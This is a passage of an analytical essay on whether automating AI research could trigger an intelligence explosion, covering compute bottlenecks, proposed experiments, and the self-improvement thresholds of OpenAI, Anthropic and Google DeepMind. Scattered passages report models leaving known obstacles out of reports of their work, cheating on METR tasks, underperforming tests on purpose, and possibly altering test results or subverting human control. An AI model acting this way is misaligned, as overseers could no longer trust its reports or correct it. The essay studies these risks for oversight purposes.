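
Ho and Whitfill use a middle case, σ = 1, to correct their estimates of r, again giving computing power a weight of two-thirds. Doubling the number of researchers on the same chips then increases research effort by only 26 per cent, and r falls to a third of its former value, so their central estimates range from 0.4 to 0.63. The nine doublings that took 17 months without this correction take more than 23 years with it.

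The initial jump could be large even if progress then faded. The next table shows how much research effort rises when a company gets more research labour but no more computing power, for several values of σ and the same two-thirds weight.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first version) | 3.2 | 174 | no limit |
| 1 (middle case) | 2.2 | 10 | no limit |
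| 0.89 (first version, other prices) | 2.0 | 5.7 | 29 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| 0 (second version, roughly) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for 0.83 corresponds to a value that Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. This ceiling is higher than the table's because it is roughly what the formula gives when labour and computing power have equal weight (2^5 is 32). If OpenAI's budget is a good guide to the weights, the ceiling is about 8.

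A ceiling of 8 would rule out a mathematical singularity from software alone, but for a while, each year could still bring several years of progress. When σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves.

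In their study for Forethought, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing that experiments need, so the same chips could run more of them. That works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same kind, but not if useful experiments have to resemble the largest current training run. The same algorithms make that run more powerful too, and an experiment one-hundredth of its size still uses one-hundredth as much computing.

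AI could get around this bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If people need tests at a hundredth of full size and AI needed only a thousandth, the same chips could run ten times as many tests. But that would be a one-time gain, and to remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

### Where past software progress came from

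The history of language models suggests that the estimates of r credit research with some gains that came from bigger budgets. By an earlier estimate, better software made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues trained a small modern model, then put back older versions of its components one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components saved less than half of the computing. The modern components and the change from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates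 for better data and other changes they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at this scale.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 8-fold at an easy text-prediction target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives an early Transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing a budget between model size and training data multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else they included multiplies it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The Transformer and the budget rule, whose value depends on scale, account for 88 per cent of those doublings.

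This matters because bigger budgets can make an old invention look like continuing progress. The Transformer appeared in 2017, and at that year's budgets its advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold. More computing power was enough to raise that to about 350-fold, without further invention. A company whose budget had stayed at the 2017 level would have got the 77-fold gain once and then needed a new invention to improve further. Yet historical estimates include the later rise in software progress, and estimates of r then treat it as a result of research. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias r upwards for a company working with fixed chips.

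In a starker example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger models with one newer efficiency technique appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs. But the series is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so against them it doesn't improve.

Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Those figures still leave a 6.5-fold gap to the original estimate. They also don't cover most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which may depend on scale differently.

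Software progress may also need less scale than the past suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If they had expected no more chips, they would have looked harder for methods that make the most of the chips they had. Automated researchers could do the same. But useful discoveries might still be difficult to recognise without a lot of computing. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing to find and check. A researcher with a small machine could have seen that the Transformer was better, but not that it would eventually be hundreds of times better.

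### How close present systems are to the threshold

Full automation isn't strictly necessary for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already speed up without more staff or computing power, with the help of AI as it is today. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better software > 1

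They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. They set the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With those returns, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing. A 4.5-point gain in ability must therefore double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

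To estimate what AI has added so far, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Surveyed Anthropic staff thought Claude made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

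That conclusion depends a good deal on r. With different returns to research, the requirement changes as follows:

| r | Research effort each point must add |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.4 | 11% |
| 1.9 | 8% |

The figure of 9 per cent a point is almost certainly too high, although it would already be enough if Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate is right. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and quadrupling what staff get done doesn't quadruple research effort, because research also needs computing power. If labour has a weight of one-third, quadrupling what staff get done multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent a point. The loop would then need to be about five times stronger, which is the lower end of Naam's range.

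An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest models. The staff's estimate has since risen to about 12 times for the company's best internal model. If these estimates are right and the rise from 4 to 12 took fewer than eight points, those points would be above the 15 per cent threshold. Such surveys are too weak to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the calculation shows how quickly the answer could change if each point is becoming more valuable.

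The value of a point should rise as AI takes over more of the work and becomes cheaper to run. Tadepalli models these effects separately, with one number for how quickly better technology increases AI's research output per chip and another for how quickly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out computing bottlenecks.

Even if AI crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of model-building that are easy to check and then has to wait for progress on the rest. AlphaEvolve's work on a single kernel had a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration might be confined to abilities that help with AI research, such as optimising code, and have much less effect on the rest of the economy.

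The evidence so far is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Parker Whitfill worked on both estimates of the bottleneck and on the threshold calculation, and Cheryl Wu worked on two of the three.

### Adding better chips to the loop

All these calculations hold hardware fixed. That assumption is roughly right over a few months, but over several years AI could help design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. That would relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments.

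Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which automation can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas in two ways. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and greater economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty.

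Two loops can therefore be explosive together even if each would fade by itself. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up further software progress by 0.7 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in hardware speeds up further hardware progress by 0.6 per cent. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because both figures are below 1, with shortfalls of 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in either field speeds up progress in the other by 0.4 per cent. With two fields, growth is explosive if the product of the cross-effects is greater than the product of the shortfalls. Here the products are 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) and 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4), so growth is explosive.

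Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields. The simulation reaches a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

So an r below 1 for software alone wouldn't rule out an explosion, though it would make a sudden one less likely. The six-year figure comes from an equation that reaches infinity, so it is probably a sign that the combined loop could be strong, not a forecast. Hardware also depends on things that research can't speed up much. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

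### Data and the limits of parallel work

A shortage of data could slow AI progress even if there are enough chips. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Problems with checkable answers can partly replace text, and AI research has many of them, so a text shortage may slow AI research less than it slows other fields. Some apparent software progress may have come from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering old data gives a one-time gain, whereas AI might be able to keep producing new training problems.

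The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may be a more serious limit. In the usual growth equation, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there is a limit to how many researchers' work a project can divide up, coordinate and combine at any one time. For instance, some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

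Better tools, such as a system for coordinating teams of agents, can raise this maximum. The effect depends on how fast the maximum rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, it doesn't change the result. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly than technology in general, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell therefore thinks that an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast the maximum rises. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which agents stopped finding much after a few thousand dollars of spending, suggests that the maximum is rather low for current agents.

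### An experiment that could decide between the estimates

More historical data of the same kind won't settle the value of σ, because computing power, staff and training runs all grew together. Someone has to change one while holding the others fixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and computing, and using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. Putting these ideas together gives an experiment like this:

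1. Give many teams of agents the same task, such as making the training of a language model more efficient, and the same amount of time.
2. Randomly vary the number of agents in each team and, separately, the computing power for their experiments. Some teams should get very little.
3. Try each team's best method in a training run much larger than any the team could afford, and measure how much it helps.

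In this test, running a thousand times as many agents on the same chips should raise research effort about 174-fold under Whitfill and Wu's first version, hardly at all under their second, and about tenfold in Ho and Whitfill's middle case. The third step is essential because a method found on a small budget is of little use to an AI company if it stops working at full scale. The experiment would also show how many agents can work together before they mostly repeat each other's work, which Trammell wants to measure.

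The experiment would have to run long enough for teams to adapt to their chip budgets. A team that suddenly loses most of its chips may do badly for a month before finding ways to work with fewer, and researchers in a real software explosion would have strong reason to do the same. The agents would also have to be good enough at research to stand in for those that would do it after full automation. Otherwise, failures caused by poor judgement could be mistaken for the effects of a chip shortage.

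The main obstacle is the full-size test, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies could provide some of the evidence more cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI for research. There are no public figures for spending on running AI for research, although OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than software is improving, r may already be lower than the historical estimates.

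## What would have to change in a given system, and how it would show

The returns to research describe a company or a whole field, and they matter most once AI does nearly all of the research. An example of a single system is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. If someone told it to build a better version of itself and set that version to work on the next one, it would face five obstacles.

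| What is missing | Kind of obstacle | Could OpenAI remove it by decision alone? | What would show that it had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable choice of research questions | Ability | No | Ideas the agent chose work out in new models as often as ideas people chose |
| Trustworthy checking of its own results | Ability | No | People who recheck its findings rarely overturn one |
| Access to training runs and chips | Resources for a customer, permission inside OpenAI | Yes, for its own agents | Agents start large training runs on their own authority |
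| A successor that is better at research | Ability | No | The successor beats its predecessor at the same research on the same chips |
| People no longer approving each step | Permission | Yes | Records show no human decision between one model and the next |

### The missing abilities

OpenAI treats choosing research questions as a later stage. Fortune (2026) reports that the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would, unlike its present "research intern", set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. So even on OpenAI's schedule, this ability is more than a year away. People could still make the most important choices then, since OpenAI plans only to reduce supervision.

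GPT-6.2 Astra's work may be slightly harder to check than GPT-6 Astra's. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. If an agent leaves out an obstacle, others may not know to check whether the result still stands, and the next agent may build on an unsound result.

Small error rates matter a lot because a new model combines many changes. If an agent picks 20 changes and 5 per cent of the changes it approves do harm, the chance that all 20 are harmless is about 36 per cent (0.95^20). If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the chance rises to 82 per cent. One harmful change won't necessarily ruin a model, but finding which of the 20 caused a problem may take several more training runs.

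In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI worries about a worse version of this, in which a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, yet weaken the research and safety measures behind later models.

New models usually beat old ones at something, but self-improvement requires them to be better at the research that produces the next model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better slides, spreadsheets and legal documents, along with cleaner code. The cleaner code, unlike the slides, probably helps OpenAI build its next model. A company can aim for a model that is good at research, but it has to see the model do research to know whether it succeeded.

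### What a company could change by decision

A customer's agent can't retrain GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could train a model whose weights are public, and its labour would cost little. Output from GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million tokens. Chan and colleagues used a rate of half a million tokens for a working day of AI research, so a day's output would cost $20, plus the cost of what the agent reads. But the customer can't afford the chips for a competitive training run.

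OpenAI has the same model's weights and the chips, so inside the company this obstacle is a matter of permission. Agents there already launch some training runs. OpenAI could let them launch larger ones immediately, though it would have to take the chips from other uses.

Approval also depends on permission, and the checks involved lengthen the generation time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the controls the company introduced for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. A model has to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before staff can use it. Its use is then restricted for a period before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Software monitors its work and alerts people who can stop it.

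Approval time matters more as everything else speeds up. Suppose one round of improvement needs 50 approvals, one after another, and each takes half a working day, for a total of five weeks. Removing them would shorten the round by less than a fifth if the rest of the work takes five months, but by half if it takes five weeks. Commercial pressure to drop approvals will therefore probably grow as the agents improve.

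If OpenAI removed all human checks on its research agents today, the agents would probably run a great many poorly chosen and poorly checked experiments. That might waste a lot of computing or produce a worse model, but it would be unlikely to start an intelligence explosion. If the agents had the abilities they now lack, however, a company could switch to autonomous research in a day, and nobody outside would see any change in its products. How long it takes to move from assisted to autonomous research therefore depends on management decisions as well as technical progress.

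Outsiders may also have some control over what AI systems are permitted to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) links to a report on a lawsuit by California nonprofits against five groups of AI developers. Among other things, the nonprofits want a court to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Such a ruling would forbid that last step without changing the agents' abilities.

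### What OpenAI's High rating means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that no GPT-5.6 model reached the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra High, making it the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released with it, stayed below the threshold.

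OpenAI uses five tests to help decide:

- **Internal Research Debugging** gives the model code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and asks for the cause. In September the set had 41 real bugs, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix.
- **KernelGen 1P** asks for a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on OpenAI's own chips, with the same output.
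- **NanoGPT**, like the public speedrun, asks for faster training of a small language model.
- **PostTrainBench Lite** is a shorter version of PostTrainBench, the test of further training.
- **MLE-Bench Revised** asks the model to train others on data from machine-learning competitions, and ranks the results against reference solutions.

These tests are demanding. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems (78 per cent) in September, and OpenAI still placed that result below its indicative threshold for High. On NanoGPT, the best human solution at the time cut training time by about 72 per cent compared with the version the model starts from.

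thezvi thinks the five tests don't give a complete picture, but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally. He also points out that Sol and Astra score almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although only Astra reached High. General ability, as the index measures it, is therefore a rough guide to how useful a model is for research.

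The High level falls well short of autonomous self-improvement. Its definition makes this fairly clear, because it describes an assistant that works with a researcher. Giving each researcher the equivalent of one capable engineer would roughly double the research workforce, but in Ho and Whitfill's middle case, doubling the workforce with the same chips raises research effort by only about 26 per cent.

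The tests also don't cover most of what the agent lacks. Someone else has chosen every problem, and a program or a known answer can show whether the model solved it. Six tasks in the September debugging set come closer to open research, because the model must notice bad behaviour or faulty training tasks without being told what to look for. But none of the tests requires the model to decide what OpenAI should work on next.

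The training tests are small as well. In the September version of PostTrainBench Lite, the agent had one chip and five hours, and the largest model it worked on had about 4 billion parameters. For a full score, the trained model had to match the version that the original developers had tuned to follow instructions. Even a model that earned a full score would therefore be far less capable than the agent that trained it. OpenAI says that success on NanoGPT doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and operate training runs at the largest scale.

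The High rating for self-improvement requires OpenAI to have stronger security controls, but not to use the model less in its own research. OpenAI says High is a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that the company needs to have made significant progress on safety and security before a model reaches the next level.

### How far away Critical is

The next level is Critical, which OpenAI defines as a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". A model reaches this level if it meets either a leading indicator, which is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a lagging one, which is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of the lagging indicator is an improvement like that from o1 to o3 in four weeks. If a model reaches Critical,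 OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

By the usual measures, OpenAI's progress is far below five times its 2024 pace. Five times Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year would be about 70 points a year, but OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year. The comparison is rough because a generation of models does not correspond to a fixed number of points, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

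A company could also reach Critical without an intelligence explosion, because it could make progress at five times the 2024 pace for years without speeding up any further. The definition treats full automation and very fast progress as one condition, but a company could have either without the other. It could meet the lagging indicator while people still made the key decisions, if AI helped them enough. A superhuman research agent that was short of chips might produce much less than a fivefold speed-up.

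*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI certifies itself and that the threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI hasn't specified how to compare one generation's improvement with another's, or how many months "several" is. The post also argues that both indicators come too late, because one requires a model that already does AI research better than the best people and the other requires months of very fast progress. If "several" means three, a company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop.

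The objection about timing is strong, but the one about self-certification is only partly right. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. But Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR tested the next flagship model before release and concluded that it did not reach Critical. OpenAI's leadership still makes the decision, after a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, according to the company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

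It is also hard to tell from the GPT-6.2 card how far the model is from the Critical level in self-improvement. The card's table of contents lists tests for Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it lists only tests for High abilities and some additional assessments.

The post proposes a simpler rule, under which development would halt once METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passed two months. Two months of skilled work is about 340 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from the 27 hours METR reported in November, it would reach 340 hours in about 13 months.

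This rule would be clearer than OpenAI's, but the time horizon isn't yet reliable enough for a rule to depend on it so heavily. Buntz reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more than any other public model METR had evaluated. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the same attempts as successes, so the model was either nowhere near the proposed limit or most of the way there. METR considered none of the figures robust.

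### The thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The LessWrong post points out that Anthropic has used a much lower threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, so close to 2 that the threshold is well within the estimate's range of error.

The answer also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. METR's comparison leaves out the industry's jump of about 90 per cent in the spring of 2024. Measuring from before that jump, and assuming that Anthropic shared in it, would give about 3.6 times the old pace (1.9 × 1.9) from the same recent data.

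METR and Anthropic have disagreed about this kind of evidence since the company's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model of its own, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument and found several faults:

- The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor, so it was little evidence about the overall risk.
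- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. Relying on such evidence was reasonable for a model that outsiders had been using, but the evidence would be much weaker for an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company could report anything.

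The objection about partial automation turned out to matter most. When Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, it disagreed with METR about whether the speed-up was slightly below or slightly above a factor of 2. Neither thought the models could do the research alone, so settling the disagreement would provide little evidence about whether Anthropic had an autonomous loop.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates the two ideas. One level covers AI that has already made AI progress substantially faster than before, and another covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. This seems the clearest of the three schemes, because it allows for fast progress with people still in charge. It is also the only one of the three to mention cost, which matters because an automated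 researcher that costs far more than a person wouldn't enlarge the workforce much. But "substantially" is even less precise than OpenAI's "several months".

### A test over several rounds

None of these thresholds directly measures whether each system is better than the last at producing the next one. A company could test that:

1. Give the current system a fixed stock of chips, a fixed period and a fixed group of people, and have it produce a successor. Record every human intervention.
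2. Give the successor the same chips, period and people, and have it produce the next model.
3. Separately, give the original system the successor's starting point (its weights, code and research notes) and the same resources, and see how much it can improve on them.
4. Repeat this for at least four rounds.

The chips have to stay fixed, but the number of agents can change, because a successor can be better partly by needing less computing power per agent.

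Without the third step, a shrinking gain would be hard to interpret, because the successor might be no better at research, or it might be better but face harder problems now that the easy discoveries are gone. If the original system does just as well from the same starting point, the successor is no better at research. The table shows invented results for the improvement in each round.

| Outcome | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Original system, given round 4's starting point | Total gain |
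|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successors no better at research | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% | 7% | 61% |
| Better, but ideas get harder faster | 20% | 17% | 14% | 12% | 6% | 79% |
| Better, and just keeping pace | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 107% |
| Accelerating | 20% | 24% | 29% | 35% | 4% | 159% |

Someone who looked only at the models would see steady improvement in all four cases. After two rounds the totals would range from 37 to 49 per cent, a difference that luck could easily explain. Even in the second case, where the successors clearly do better research than the original, the process is fading.

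A company could also keep the size of the improvement constant and measure how long each round takes, which would show whether the generation time was falling. Repeating the test with no people involved would show whether the process depended on human help.

The main problem is cost. If repeated runs of the same round differ by about 3 percentage points, a company needs around five runs of each round to tell a 24 per cent gain from a 20 per cent gain. With full-sized models and three-month rounds, the test would take a year and require five parallel sets of training runs, plus the comparisons with the original system. A company is unlikely to keep its chip supply fixed for that long while its competitors buy more.

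A cheaper version would keep the same pretrained network and let each system redo only the later stages of training. Each round might then take weeks, but the gains would be smaller and would probably run out sooner, because much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. If progress accelerated anyway, that would be strong evidence for a self-reinforcing loop. If it levelled off, the pretrained network might be the reason, so the result would be much less informative about the full process.

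METR's assessment of Anthropic couldn't isolate the loop in this way because the company's staff, methods and computing power were all changing. The closest experiment so far is the comparison of improvement procedures in *Hyperagents*, but the underlying language model never changed.

### Indicators from ordinary work

Companies could also track automation without running an experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for this, including capital's share of research spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

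If AI replaces research staff, spending should move from wages to computing. But computing's share of spending also rises when a company buys more chips for its experiments, and it was already rising before AI did much research. That share would be a more useful measure if companies separated the cost of running AI as a research worker from the cost of the experiments.

Changes in how researchers spend their time may be more informative, because they could show which obstacle AI is overcoming. If researchers stop writing code and review it instead, AI has taken over the writing but not the checking. If they also spend less time on review and later find no more mistakes than before, the checking has probably improved. If they stop choosing experiments, either the agents have become good at choosing them or managers have decided to let the agents try. Distinguishing between these explanations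 would require knowing how the experiments turned out.

The number of subversion incidents measures whether people can still control the process, which bears more on the futurist singularity than on the speed of progress. But a low count could mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the company rarely catches them.

OpenAI has published one figure of this general type. Fortune reports that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the organisation would have 4.1 times as much labour as its staff alone. With the one-third weight for labour used earlier, that would multiply research effort by about 1.6. The true effect could be much smaller if agents spend many of those days on work of little value, because the figure doesn't measure what they achieve.

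The most convincing evidence that a loop had become autonomous would be several changes together: people step in less often, later checks find no more errors than before, the time between models shortens, and progress speeds up without faster growth in staff or chips. No single indicator, including a rise in agent use, could establish it.

### What can mislead

Staff are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

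The tools in that 2025 trial are long out of date, so its result doesn't show how much AI helps now. But people probably haven't become much better at judging their own speed, so the poll in which Anthropic's staff estimated a twelvefold productivity gain may have the same weakness. Tasks in the trial took about one and a half times as long as the programmers thought. An error of that size would reduce a twelvefold gain to eightfold, which is still large, but there is no reason to think the error is the same size when people hand over whole projects.

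A better survey would have a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, as METR recommended to Anthropic. A randomised trial would be better still. A company could choose at random which small projects may use its newest model and which must use the previous one, then compare how long they take and how reliable the results are. This would measure the effect of one new model without asking anyone to work without AI.

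Tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI changed its self-improvement tests with GPT-5.6 because models were nearing the maximum score on one old test and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Near the maximum, even a large improvement barely changes the score. Unsolvable problems also make scores level off, but below 100 per cent, so the models appear to have reached the limit of their own abilities.

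Results also depend on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with specially adapted software on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns new skills, but 62.7 per cent with the test's standard software. A developer that improved only this software could appear to have built a much better model. The higher score may be the right one for judging what an application can do, but a successor model and its predecessor need to use the same software when they are compared.

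A model may also score below its ability on a test without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this when OpenAI pushed it to.

Finally, the companies decide what outsiders see. Anthropic says it redacts details because they could help competitors. That is a fair reason to withhold training methods, but it applies much less to the results of a test over several rounds. A company could publish how long each round took, how large the gain was, how the original system did from the same starting point and how often people stepped in, without revealing its methods. An outside assessor could check those numbers against the company's records.
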